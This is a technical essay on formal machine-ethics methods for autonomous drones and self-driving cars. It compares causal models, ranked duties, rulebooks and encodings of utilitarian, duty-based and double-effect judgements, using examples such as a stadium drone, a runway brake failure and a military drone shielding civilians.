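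*A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) illustrates the mechanism with a reading lamp. If someone presses the switch and the bulb is not broken, the light comes on, and if the light is on, the person can read. Pressing the switch is an action, while whether the bulb is broken is a background condition because the person doesn't control it when choosing. The mechanism consists of equations such as "light_on := press and not bulb_broken", in which the left side is true exactly when the right side is. The equations must not be circular, so that the program can work out every consequence step by step from the action and the background.

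The stadium drone could look like this:

```
actions:       climb, do_nothing
background:    people_below, aircraft_above
consequences:  collision, passengers_hurt, crowd_hurt, rule_broken
mechanism:     collision       := climb and aircraft_above
               passengers_hurt := collision
               crowd_hurt      := people_below and not climb
               rule_broken     := climb
utilities:     passengers_hurt -20, crowd_hurt -100, rule_broken -1
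intentions:    for climb:      climb, not crowd_hurt
               for do_nothing: do_nothing
```

The numbers are based on an assumed two injuries from the collision and ten from the fall, at 10 points per injured person. Avoiding a harm adds as many points as the harm subtracts, as in the trolley model of Lindner and colleagues. Utilities in HERA are whole numbers, so at 1 point per person, the smallest possible penalty for breaking the altitude rule would equal the penalty for injuring one person. At 10 points per person, it is a tenth of that, although this ratio is just as arbitrary.

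### What the formats can express

The three formats differ in how they handle the degree of harm. A two-valued fact such as "people in the stadium harmed" covers both one broken wrist and fifty deaths. Bonnemains and colleagues note that their functions would also work with three or more values. HERA already uses numbers, but the modeller has to put deaths, injuries and broken rules on the same scale. In their basic form, all three formats treat outcomes as certain, so the modeller has to record the people in the aircraft as either harmed or unharmed, even though the aircraft may or may not survive.

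HERA's greatest advantage is in how it represents causation. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier present an earlier version of their own model in *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*. They acknowledge there that the model's step from event to outcome does not distinguish causing something from preventing something that was about to happen. They therefore add a relation that lets the modeller declare by hand that one fact is a way to bring about another.

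HERA computes causal links with a but-for test. One thing causes another if both are true and the second would be false had the first been false. To apply the test, the program sets the supposed cause to false, ignores the equation that normally determines it, and recalculates the rest.

In the description above, suppose the drone climbs and hits the aircraft, and then set "collision" to false. The crowd is still safe, because the drone has still climbed, so the collision did not save anyone. Now replace one line of the mechanism:

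```
crowd_hurt := people_below and not collision
```

In this version, the drone would fall on the stadium without the collision, so the test counts the collision as a cause of the crowd's safety. Yet the table of facts and the eight features are identical for the two versions, since the same people get hurt in both. The doctrine of double effect depends on whether the collision causes the crowd's safety, so it can't be applied using the facts or features alone.

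Which events get negative points also matters. Even when the collision saves the crowd, the passengers' injuries do not help to save it, because the crowd would be just as safe if everyone on board escaped unhurt. The description gives negative points to the injuries but not to the collision, so a program checking for a harmful means would find none unless the modeller had also marked the collision as bad.

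The but-for test can also give strange results. Lindner and colleagues describe an overloaded boat whose crew throw the heaviest passenger into the sea to save the other three. If they had not, the boat would have sunk and he would have drowned with the rest, so under the test, throwing him overboard is not a cause of his death. Lindner and Bentzen point out a similar failure when someone shoots a person who is already dying of poison. They know of more elaborate definitions of causation but use the simple one because it is enough for their examples.

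All three formats can represent an *omission* as an option, but they treat it differently. Lindner and colleagues give refraining its own variable and deliberately leave it out of the equations, so refraining may let harm happen but never directly causes it. The stadium description does the same. The crowd gets hurt if the drone does nothing, yet the but-for test does not identify "do_nothing" as the cause. It would be the cause if the modeller had written "do_nothing" in place of "not climb", even though each option would still have the same outcome as before. The University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics*, a set of teaching slides on HERA, concludes that a robot that remains inactive always satisfies a principle of doing no harm.

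That is a reasonable way to describe a bystander who leaves a switch alone, but it seems wrong for a drone, which is itself the object that falls on people. The eight features present the same choice, because a modeller could record the fall under f5, as harm that the drone merely allows. The tunnel example suggests f2, since the car that drives straight on counts as harming the child.

The eight features do not include *intention*. Bonnemains and colleagues also leave it out, and assume that the agent never wants anything bad to happen. In HERA, the modeller lists the intentions for each action. A drone built to ram aircraft might climb along the same path and injure the same people as the stadium drone, and its description would differ only in that list. The program checks little about the list except that the action can influence each item on it.

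*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) proposes a way to derive intentions from the causal model and the utilities. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would prefer a different action were that outcome guaranteed whatever it did. The drone intends the crowd's safety when it climbs, because doing nothing would score better than climbing if the crowd were safe either way. It does not intend the passengers' injuries, because climbing would still score better if they were going to be hurt anyway. Deriving intentions this way makes it harder to enter a flattering one by hand, though the result still depends on numbers someone chose.

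None of the three formats can represent time pressure. The drone's few seconds of power create the dilemma, but they do not appear in any of the encodings and matter only because they rule out other options, such as flying to the car park. The formats also assume a single choice, whereas a real machine keeps updating its choice as it moves. The University of Edinburgh slides mention an experiment by Alan Winfield and colleagues in which a robot had to intercept other robots, standing in for people, before they reached a dangerous area. When two of them were equally far away, it sometimes switched between them until it was too late to save either, which a modeller would not think to list as an option.

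### What the modeller decides beforehand

By the time a program applies an ethical principle, people have already made many of the decisions that determine the answer.

The modeller first chooses which facts to include. Bonnemains and colleagues illustrate their model with a military drone on its way to destroy a missile launcher that threatens an ammunition factory. The launcher fires at a supply shed near some civilians. The drone can block the missile, which would destroy the drone, or carry on and let the missile hit. Their description has four facts: whether the people are safe, whether the drone is intact, whether it has reached its goal, and whether the factory is safe from attack. Destroying the launcher both achieves the goal and makes the factory safe, so this benefit appears twice. A single fact covers all the civilians, however many there are. A program that only counted good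 facts would let the missile hit, because that option has three and blocking the missile has one. Bonnemains and colleagues can avoid this by ranking people above goods, which is a further decision by the modeller.

Adding a fact can have as much effect as splitting one. In the example of the man on the bridge, the paper at first lists only who lives and who dies, and the five lives outweigh the one. When it adds that whoever pushes him becomes a murderer, one of its two methods for comparing sets of facts no longer favours pushing.

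A longer list is less likely to leave something out, but it requires more such choices. *REBAR* (2026), a framework for scoring the ethical behaviour of autonomous systems, was tried on a small drone that searches an area for military targets such as a mobile radar. Its developers broke five ethical principles down into 135 separate things to observe. Each observation still depends on equipment, and Bonnemains and colleagues stress that people select and calibrate the sensors and decide how to interpret the data. For example, a drone whose only camera points downwards can collect plenty of data about the crowd but will miss the aircraft.

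The modeller also decides who counts as affected. Bonnemains and colleagues concede that nobody can compute the consequences for everyone, so they include only the people and goods they consider relevant, and assume that all human lives are equal. Bjørgen and colleagues use separate features for harm to the owner or user and harm to anyone else, which allows a program to value the car's passenger more or less than the child. Lindner and Bentzen add an explicit list of people to the HERA format and record who gains and who loses from each action, but their model leaves out anyone the agent doesn't know about. If the wreckage of the stadium drone came down on a street, none of the encodings above would include the people there.

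The *list of options* may matter most. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a program called Juno, which uses a format like HERA's and automatically constructs the cases to compare from the available actions, but someone still has to supply those actions. In the stadium story, the only alternative to climbing is to crash into "the stadium", which treats the packed stands and the pitch as one place. A full-size pitch has some two dozen people on about 7,000 square metres, or roughly one for every 300 square metres. A drone with enough power to climb could probably steer for an empty patch of grass, and adding that option to the list would remove most of the dilemma.

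Options can also disappear because nobody wrote down an assumption. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. Software that tries to construct a controller from this requirement reports that none can exist, because it allows for the possibility that a wall will move and hit the robot. The problem becomes solvable once an engineer adds that walls do not move, which a person would have taken for granted.

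Finally, the machine has to *recognise the dilemma*. Bonnemains and colleagues assume that it has already done so. One possible test is whether every available option leads to at least one bad fact. Breaking the altitude rule counts as a bad fact, so this test would report a dilemma above the stadium even if the sky were empty. A stricter test could count only injuries to people, but it would find no dilemma if the drone had failed to detect the aircraft. When the test finds no dilemma, the drone carries on with its ordinary fallback and never runs the ethical program.

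Changing a single value in the HERA description can remove the dilemma. For example, the aircraft may have already flown past, making "aircraft_above" false and leaving everything else the same. If the climb itself carries the drone clear of the stadium, climbing now hurts nobody. It only breaks the altitude rule, which counts for 1 point against 100, and few people would call that a dilemma. If only a collision with the aircraft could have kept the drone off the crowd, the drone now falls on the same people whether it climbs or not, so the dilemma disappears because no option helps.

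So the same change makes the problem easy in one version and hopeless in the other, though the versions differ by one word in one equation. Bonnemains and colleagues argue that writing a dilemma down makes its subjective parts easier to find, not that it makes the dilemma objective. Here, an engineer who disagreed with the result could at least point to the line that produced it.

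## Ranking duties and choosing the least serious breach

One of the simplest ways for software to choose between the options in a dilemma is to use a ranked list of duties. The software works out which duties each option may breach and takes the option whose breaches are least serious. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues applied this idea to an uncrewed aircraft in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013), using a program they called Ethan, and extended the work in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016).

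In Ethan, an ethical concern is a duty such as "do not collide with people", and an ethical policy ranks the concerns by how serious it is to breach them. Some earlier systems used a veto instead. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons, built by Arkin and his colleagues, which blocked any use of lethal force that broke a prohibition. Under a veto, a weapon can always hold its fire, but in a dilemma forced by a fault, every option may break a prohibition, and a veto would then block everything the drone could do. Ethan may therefore breach a concern, but only if it has no better option.

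### Beliefs, goals and plans

Ethan makes the drone's high-level decisions and leaves the steering to conventional control software. It follows the belief-desire-intention model, a common design for such programs. A belief is a stored statement, possibly false, about the drone or its surroundings. A desire, or goal, is something the program is meant to achieve, such as completing the mission. An intention is a goal the program is pursuing, together with the remaining steps.

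The programmer also supplies plans, each with a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. In one take-off plan, the trigger is the goal of completing the mission, the condition is that the drone has a route and believes all is well, and the step is to follow the route. Like Prolog, Ethan treats whatever it cannot derive as false, so it believes all is well until a sensor reports a brake failure. The ordinary take-off plans then become unavailable. Since a sensor may miss the failure, the 2016 paper concludes only that the agent picks the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs".

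Ethan does no ethical reasoning in normal flight. The team assumed that the programmer's plans are ethical, because engineers can check them before take-off against the Rules of the Air, the regulations that pilots follow. Ethical reasoning starts only if no plan is available or a plan has not worked, because the drone then needs new plans that nobody has checked.

In the paper's example of a failed plan, another aircraft approaches the drone head-on. The drone turns right, as the rules require, but the other aircraft keeps coming. Ethan doesn't use the same plan twice for the same goal and has no other, so it requests new ones. It then tries a left turn, which breaks the rule about turning right but, according to the planner, risks no collision. When the other aircraft matches that turn too, the drone returns to base.

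Starting ethical reasoning so late keeps the ethical part of the program small, but it leaves out the less serious choices involved in ordinary fallbacks. Return-to-home is an ordinary plan, so a drone running Ethan would fly back to a crowded take-off point unless the programmer had included a check for people in that plan.

### How Ethan gets new plans

When the ordinary plans run out, the program goes through these steps:

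1. It sends a planner its current goal and a list of the ethical concerns that apply, without their ranks.
2. The planner returns new plans, each labelled with the concerns it may breach.
3. The program compares the labels under its ethical policy and carries out the best plan.
4. If that plan fails, the program rules it out and takes the best of the rest.

The planner could have done the ranking itself, but the team preferred not to reveal the policy to it.

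Most of the practical difficulty is in finding and labelling the options, which is the planner's job. The prototype had no general planner, so the researchers wrote a small one for each scenario, with the options and labels already in it. Their examples therefore show how Ethan chooses between labelled options, but not whether software could find and label them in the few seconds a fault may allow.

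The labels also depend on the situation. The paper starts from four general concerns, ranked from most to least serious: harm to people, harm to animals, damage to the drone and damage to other property. Moving ten metres to the left may harm people when the drone is on the ground but be harmless in the air, so each phase of flight has its own list of concrete concerns. The paper writes each entry as E(c, φ, i), where c is the phase, φ the concern and i its rank. A higher rank means a more serious breach.

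The concrete lists are supposed to refine the general order, but they don't quite follow it. The general order ranks damage to the drone as worse than damage to other property, while the lists for both fault cases below rank it as the least serious harm. Either ranking would lead to the same choices in those cases. With dozens of flight phases, though, someone would have to check each list against the general order.

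### The plan ordering

Ethan favours the plan that breaches the fewest concerns, "both in number and in gravity", and gravity comes first. Let S1 be the set of concerns that plan p1 may breach, and S2 the set for plan p2. In its corrected form, the definition makes p1 more ethical than p2, written p1 ≻ p2, if either of these conditions holds:

1. S2 contains a concern that ranks higher than every concern in S1.
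2. At some rank i, S1 contains fewer concerns than S2, and at every rank above i the concerns in the two sets match one for one.

If neither plan comes out ahead, they are equally ethical.

The paper prints S2 in both places in the first condition. No concern can rank higher than every member of a set that includes it, so the condition can never be true as printed. The second S2 must be S1. A summary in Dennis's 2023 slides, *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, supports this reading. It compares the worst concern that only one plan breaches with the worst that only the other breaches, then compares the number of breaches if those concerns are equally bad.

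The misprint turns out to be harmless, because the second condition already covers the first. If S2 contains a concern that outranks everything in S1, then S1 has none at that rank, which is fewer than one, and nothing above it to match. The whole definition therefore reduces to one line. Writing n(p, k) for the number of concerns of rank k that plan p may breach:

```
p1 ≻ p2  if, for some rank i,
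         n(p1, i) < n(p2, i)  and  n(p1, k) = n(p2, k) for every k > i
```

This is a *lexicographic ordering*, named after the way dictionaries order words, by first letter and then by later letters only if the earlier ones are the same. Here, options are compared by their most serious breaches first, so no number of lesser breaches can outweigh one of a higher rank.

### Brake failure on the runway

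A drone is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A crewed aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are runway lights on both sides, and an airport worker has strayed onto the ground to the right. The planner offers three routes. The table shows how many concerns each route may breach, with the most serious concerns on the left.

| | Crewed aircraft (4) | People (3) | Airport hardware (2) | Own aircraft (1) |
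|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Turn right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Straight on | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Going straight on is the worst option because it is the only one with a breach in the first column, even though it breaches one concern and the others each breach two. Turning right is worse than turning left in the second column, so the drone turns left, putting the lights and itself at risk.

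The paper's code listing for this case numbers the concerns in reverse, from 4 for the drone itself down to 1 for the crewed aircraft. If the program treated 4 as the most serious, as the text does, the drone would drive straight into the crewed aircraft. The numbers in the text are the ones to follow, because the paper reports that the drone turns left and the listing for the intruder case gives the highest number to the worst breach. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, warns that a small typing error could completely reverse the priorities of a different robot. A reversed ranking is at least easy to spot, because it puts runway lights before people.

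### Low fuel

In the paper's other fault case, the drone receives a low-fuel alert and cannot find a safe place to land. The planner again returns three options.

| | People (5) | Critical infrastructure (4) | Objects on the ground (3) | 500-foot low-flying rule (2) | Own aircraft (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field with power lines | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Field with people | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
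| Empty public road | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The field with people ranks worst in the first column. The other two options rank equally on infrastructure, so landing on the road is the least serious breach because it does not risk hitting objects on the ground.

The ranking affects the choice here only by putting people before infrastructure. The field with power lines breaches everything that the road breaches, so the road would be the better option under any order of the concerns. All three options break the low-flying rule, so that rule doesn't affect the choice.

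The result depends much more on which concerns each option is labelled as breaching. If the planner noticed a cyclist on the road and added the concern about people to that option, the road would become the worst choice and the drone would land among the power lines. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* describes a similar emergency landing with a shorter policy, in which the power-line field and the road breach only the concern about property. The ordering therefore treats them as equally ethical, despite the cables over the field.

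### What the labels leave out

Ethan records that an option may breach a concern, but not how badly. Suppose a designer applied the ranks from the runway case to the stadium drone from the first section. Falling into the stadium would breach the concern about people, and climbing would breach the more serious concern about crewed aircraft. The drone would therefore fall, regardless of whether ten people or fifty thousand were below it.

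Giving the two concerns the same rank doesn't help. Each option would then have one breach at that rank, so lower-ranked rules would decide between them. Because climbing also breaks the altitude rule, the drone would fall on the crowd instead.

The labels don't record probability either. Suppose a drone with the low-fuel policy can reach only two fields. In one, it has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a person. The other has no people in it, but the drone is certain to hit a substation there and cut off a town's electricity. Landing in the first field may breach the concern about people, so the drone chooses the second. It would do so however large the blackout, because no damage to infrastructure can outweigh a breach of a higher concern.

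A designer could program the planner to ignore very small risks, such as those below one in 100,000. But a risk slightly above the limit would still outweigh any amount of property damage, while one slightly below it would not count at all. Choosing the limit would also be an ethical decision that is not stated in the ethical policy.

A more thorough planner could reverse the choice. A blackout may kill somebody who depends on a ventilator at home, so the planner might also add the concern about people to the substation. Both fields would then have one breach at the top rank, and the drone would choose the field with the walker because landing there spares the infrastructure. Almost any emergency landing carries some tiny risk to somebody. If the planner labelled every such risk, the most serious concern would apply to every option and could no longer separate them, so less important concerns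 would decide the choice.

As with facts, how a designer divides up the concerns matters, because the ordering counts how many are breached. If "do not hit spectators" and "do not hit players" were separate concerns of equal rank, a crash in a stadium would count as two breaches, while a crash in a busy street would count as one. Dennis and Fisher acknowledge a problem of this kind, noting that Ethan separates collisions with people from collisions with aircraft, although both are about safety, and that researchers don't yet understand what makes a suitable concern. They also leave open how far concerns need labels for severity and uncertainty.

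### The case for ranking

The main argument for a ranking is that people can understand it. Dennis and Fisher point out that drivers put up with a satnav that picks strange routes without explanation, but are less likely to accept an unexplained decision to violate their privacy. Ethan's reason for turning left fits into one sentence: turning left risked only some lights and the drone, while the other routes risked a person or a crewed aircraft.

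Readers can also work out which parts of a ranking matter. The four runway concerns can be put in 24 strict orders, and the drone turns left under the five that place the person on the ground before the lights, and the crewed aircraft before both the lights and the drone. Few people would object to those priorities. Whether the crewed aircraft should come before the person on the ground is more debatable, but it does not affect the result.

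Designers also have less to decide when they rank duties than when they assign weights. They have to decide that a person matters more than a runway light, but not how many lights would outweigh a person. The utilities in the earlier description of the stadium needed an arbitrary ten points per injured person. A ranking needs no such number because it assumes that no number of lights could outweigh a person, which is easy to accept for a certain death but much harder for a one-in-a-million risk.

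Applying the ranking takes almost no time, because the program only compares a few rows of small numbers. Finding the options and predicting their effects takes longer, but a method based on weights also requires those steps. The ranking's simplicity also helped the team verify the program by model checking, an automatic search through every state of a model.

These advantages are greatest when there are few options and the harms clearly differ in kind, as on the runway. They are much smaller when the options differ mainly in how many people they endanger or how likely they are to hurt them. Even then, a ranking can account for severity. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) ranks outcomes for a different robot first by whether a human or a robot is harmed, then by how bad the harm is.

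### Overlapping contexts

Ethan's ranks apply to one context at a time, such as landing or taxiing. The team assumed that the drone is never in two contexts at once and that its designers know every context in advance. Nallur fairly criticises the 2016 work for assuming a single, foreseen context. Nallur also objects that the work assumes only one plan could apply, but the 2013 cases each compare three plans.

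In practice, contexts can overlap, as when a drone lands in a nature reserve. The landing policy ranks damage to the drone 1 and damage to a power line 2. The reserve policy ranks damage to the drone 1 and harm to protected birds 2. Damage to the drone is the least serious breach under both policies, but neither ranks the power line against the birds. The shared rank of 2 doesn't make those breaches equally serious, because the ranks come from separate lists. If one landing site endangers the power line and another endangers the birds, the drone has no basis for preferring either site.

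The two sites are *incomparable* rather than equally good. If they were equal, adding damage to the drone at one site would make that site the worse choice. When nobody has compared the line with the birds, the extra damage doesn't determine which site is worse. In mathematics, a ranking that allows such gaps is called a preorder. The software still has to pick a landing site, so designers must either fill the gap or accept an arbitrary choice.

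The 2013 paper suggests that in contexts designers haven't foreseen, a program run by the location could supply the concrete concerns a drone lacks. At an unfamiliar airfield, the program would specify which outcomes count as harm to people or property there, and the drone would apply its own general ranking to them. This requires the drone and the airfield's program to use the same definition of "harm".

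Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021), proposed a more general way to change values with the context. They observe that Ethan relies on an outside program to supply its rankings, but that how this would happen is not explained. In Juno, the program mentioned in the previous section, each context has a condition and a set of changes. In every cycle, Juno resets its values to their defaults, checks which conditions are true, and applies the corresponding changes. In their smart-home model, for example, leaving the house normally carries a small penalty, but the penalty is set to zero if there is a fire.

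Several contexts can apply at once in Juno, but any two that can both be true must not give the same item different values. The order in which the program applies them therefore makes no difference. This rule prevents conflicts between contexts, and the paper leaves the question of how to resolve them to future work.

The consistency check would not catch the problem in the nature reserve, because the two policies agree on the drone, the only item they share. If a designer had entered the ranks as penalties, Juno would treat the power line and the birds as equally important, although nobody had decided that they were.

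### Rules that measure the breach

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) introduced a richer kind of ranking for self-driving cars, the *rulebook*, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. Their company, nuTonomy, used it on its cars. Each rule scores how badly an outcome breaks it, for example by the speed of a collision. Two rules may have different priorities, the same priority, or priorities that can't be compared. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, there is a higher-priority rule that it breaks less badly.

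Measuring the breach solves the problem of the ten people and the fifty thousand, if the rule counts victims. But it makes the strict priority harsher in another way, because two manoeuvres almost never have exactly the same risk of collision. The rules ranked below collision avoidance would therefore hardly ever matter. A car might brake violently on a busy road just to make a tiny collision risk slightly smaller.

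Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, deals with this by giving each rule a threshold. The designer chooses a way to measure the risk of breaking the rule, and only the excess over the threshold counts:

```
counted risk = max(measured risk − threshold, 0)
```

All options below the threshold are equally acceptable under that rule, and the next rule can then decide between them.

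In the paper's example, a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), and one of the pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead might step into the road. Avoiding pedestrians ranks first and staying in the lane second. Keeping traffic moving and keeping passengers comfortable come last, and are not ranked against each other.

| | Chance of hitting a pedestrian | Speed of that collision | Other rules broken |
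|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 1 in 1,000 | 15 m/s | none |
| Slow down gently | 1 in 100 | 13 m/s | slows traffic slightly |
| Brake hard to a stop | none | – | blocks traffic, uncomfortable |
| Move over by one metre | none | – | leaves its lane |

Slowing down gently makes a collision ten times more likely, because some pedestrians take it as a sign that the car is letting them cross.

If the designer accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision, the car keeps going, because that option breaks no other rule. If the designer accepts no chance of a collision, the car brakes hard, because staying in the lane matters more than traffic or comfort. If the designer then allows a one-metre departure from the lane, the car moves over instead. The car slows down gently only under odder settings. In one of these, which would be hard to defend in public, the designer judges each option by its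 worst outcome and accepts hitting a pedestrian at 13 metres per second but not at 15.

The example involves no fault, but one is easy to add. A car without brakes can only keep going or move over. If the designer accepts the one-in-a-thousand risk, the car keeps going, and otherwise it moves over. Moving over can also be dangerous, but the example's rules don't include oncoming traffic. The paper mentions a real crash in Romania in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road.

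A threshold would also help the drone choose between the walker and the substation. If the designer accepted a one-in-a-million risk to people, the drone would land in the field with the walker. But the strict priority applies again once an option exceeds the threshold. If continuing carried a risk of 1.1 in 1,000, the car would have to take an option within the limit if it had one, however much that disrupted traffic or reduced comfort. The designer has to choose these limits, and the paper concludes that no option in its example is best under all of them.

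Rulebooks also need different rankings for different situations. *ScenicRules (2026)*, a benchmark for self-driving software, sorts its rules into groups such as road-user safety, road compliance and passenger comfort. It states that priorities depend on the driving context, and offers its own rankings only as reference points. Other 2026 papers, including *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic (2026)* and *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks (2026)*, build ranked rules into the software that plans a vehicle's path.

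Ethan only has to compare a few finished plans, whereas a car can steer and brake in endlessly many ways. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) presents a method for searching through them. The method takes the rules in order of priority. If some manoeuvres stay within the threshold for a rule, it keeps only those. If none do, it keeps the ones with the lowest risk. It then applies the next rule to the manoeuvres that remain. Since an exact search could take too long, the method limits its computation and reports, for each rule, how far its answer could be from the best one.

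Wongpiromsarn tested the method on a simulated car merging onto a motorway between two others. The priorities, in order, were avoiding a collision, not making the car behind brake, keeping a three-second gap, and comfort. The simulated drivers could respond promptly, late, weakly or not at all. The guarantee about the size of the error requires a known limit on how sharply the risk can change with a small change in the manoeuvre. Wongpiromsarn estimated this limit from sampled manoeuvres and added a safety margin, so the guarantee holds only if the estimate was high enough.

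The method also needs a complete order, so a designer must rank any incomparable rules or give them equal priority before the search begins. In the merging test, sharp acceleration and sharp steering had equal priority, and the program combined them in a weighted sum. Weights are fairly harmless at the bottom of the list, where they trade one kind of discomfort for another. Combining the risks to a pedestrian and a passenger in the same way would require the designer to decide how much each person's risk counts.

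## Testing each option against ethical theories

A program can check whether each option is acceptable under each of several ethical theories, instead of applying a single ranking of duties to every option. Bonnemains and colleagues did this for utilitarianism, duty-based ethics and the doctrine of double effect. They wrote each theory as a function that takes a decision and the current state of the world and returns a verdict of acceptable, unacceptable or undetermined. They stress that the functions are their own interpretations, since philosophers don't agree on how to put these theories into practice.

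### The three judgement functions

The *utilitarian* function compares the states that the decisions lead to. It splits the facts in each state into positive and negative ones, and counts one decision as better than another if it wins two comparisons:

1. Its positive facts are preferable to the other's (the better good).
2. Its negative facts are preferable to the other's (the lesser evil).

With two options, the one that wins both comparisons is acceptable and the other is unacceptable. If neither option wins both, the two are undetermined. With more than two, an option is acceptable only if it beats all the others, and unacceptable if it loses to any of them. If a drone can reach two equally good empty fields or a crowd, the function rejects the crowd but accepts neither field, because neither beats the other. The designer therefore has to add a rule for ties.

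Some facts, such as an injury and the loss of a factory, are hard to compare. The modeller can therefore sort facts into categories, which the paper calls *fields*, and rank the categories. As with ranked duties, if people rank above goods, any harm to people, even a bruise, is worse than any damage to goods, however large.

The *duty-based* function uses only the nature of the decision, which the modeller labels good, neutral or bad. Decisions labelled good or neutral are acceptable, whatever their consequences, and bad ones are unacceptable. In the 2016 version of the model, Bonnemains and colleagues also allowed the label "undetermined", for which the function gives no answer. The modeller makes nearly all of the moral judgement when choosing the label, and the paper offers no method for making that choice.

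*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) addresses a richer test, Kant's formula of universal law, under which a person must be able to will that everyone act on the same principle. This would replace the label with reasoning about the principle behind an act. However, someone would still have to write down that principle, and the same manoeuvre can be described as "climb to avoid a crowd" or "fly into an occupied aircraft".

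The *double effect* function accepts a decision only if it satisfies three rules:

1. The decision is good or neutral in nature.
2. No negative fact is a means to a positive fact.
3. The negative facts are proportionate to the positive facts.

One fact is proportionate to another if it is less important or about as important. The modeller states which facts are means to which, and which are proportionate to which.

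The functions give different results when a man could be pushed off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley. The utilitarian function allows pushing him, because saving five lives is preferable to saving one. The duty-based function allows only inaction, because the modeller has labelled pushing bad and inaction neutral. Double effect rules out both options, because pushing breaks the first two rules and letting five people die to spare one breaks the third.

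The three rules leave out a requirement, found in some traditional versions of the doctrine, that people who could achieve the good effect without the bad one should do so (New Catholic Encyclopedia, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The function assesses each option on its own, so it could accept two routes away from a crowd even if one injures two people and the other injures nobody.

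### Comparing sets of facts

The modeller compares single facts, but most decisions have several good and bad effects. The paper offers two ways to extend a comparison from facts to sets of facts. Here R stands for the comparison, such as "is preferable to" or "is proportionate to":

```
EachForOne:  F R G  if every f in F has some g in G with f R g
OneForEach:  F R G  if every g in G has some f in F with f R g
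```

EachForOne and OneForEach give different results in an example from the 2016 paper. Sam wants a sweet. If he steals it, he will feel guilty and be punished. He considers the guilt proportionate to having the sweet, but the punishment disproportionate. EachForOne requires every harm to be proportionate to some benefit, so the theft fails because of the punishment. OneForEach requires only that every benefit have at least one harm proportionate to it, so the theft passes because of the guilt.

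If all the facts can be ranked by importance, EachForOne tests proportionality by comparing the greatest harm with the greatest benefit, while OneForEach compares the smallest harm with the smallest benefit.

Neither criterion is a convincing account of proportionality. Sam could also kill the seller, which would lead to prison and no more sweets. This option fails under both criteria. But if the modeller added the same slight guilt as for the theft, the murder would count as proportionate to a sweet under OneForEach, and only the rule about the nature of the decision would still forbid it.

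EachForOne avoids this problem, but it doesn't add harms up. Suppose a drone could save one person by killing five others, and the modeller records each death as a separate fact. Each death is about as important as the life saved, so all five count as proportionate under both EachForOne and OneForEach. The modeller can prevent this by recording the five deaths as one fact, as the paper does for the trolley.

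Adding up the effects would deal with both problems. In *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) require the agent to believe that the total good minus the total harm exceeds a set threshold. This means assigning a number to every effect, which Bonnemains and colleagues wanted to avoid.

### The military drone

Bonnemains and colleagues tested their functions on the military drone described earlier, which can either shield civilians from a missile or go on to destroy the launcher, which also threatens an ammunition factory. The case involves no fault, since the drone works perfectly. Its two options have these effects:

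| | Civilians | Drone | Mission | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the missile | safe | destroyed | failed | threatened |
| Destroy the launcher | harmed | intact | achieved | safe |

The utilitarian function gives no verdict if people and goods are not comparable. Once the modellers rank people above goods, it rates blocking the missile as acceptable, because the civilians' safety is preferable to each of the other three benefits. The duty-based function rates both options as acceptable because the modellers assumed that both are good by nature.

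| | Utilitarian, people above goods | Duty-based | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the missile | acceptable | acceptable | unacceptable |
| Destroy the launcher | unacceptable | acceptable | acceptable under EachForOne, unacceptable under OneForEach |

Surprisingly, double effect forbids the drone from shielding the civilians. Blocking the missile satisfies the first rule because the modellers labelled it good. It also satisfies the third, since they judged the loss of the drone, the failed mission and the threat to the factory each proportionate to the civilians' safety. But it breaks the second rule, which forbids harmful means, because the drone's destruction is a negative fact that the modellers recorded as the means of saving the civilians.

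Destroying the launcher satisfies the second rule because the harm to the civilians does not help the drone reach its target. Whether it satisfies the third rule depends on the criterion used. The modellers treated the harm to the civilians as proportionate to the factory's safety, but not to keeping the drone intact. EachForOne accepts the option because the harm is proportionate to the factory's safety. OneForEach rejects it because the harm must also be proportionate to the drone's survival. OneForEach would have accepted the option if the factory's safety had been the only benefit listed, so adding a second benefit caused the rejection.

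The disagreement here comes from the modellers' value judgements as well as from the theories. For the utilitarian function, the modellers ranked any harm to people as worse than any damage to goods, but for double effect they let the safety of a factory justify harm to civilians. These choices are consistent if the factory is nearly as important as the civilians, but a modeller who thought it much less important would have produced a different table.

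### Whether a machine's loss counts as a harm

Bonnemains and colleagues are uneasy about this result and ask whether people should expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is at risk.

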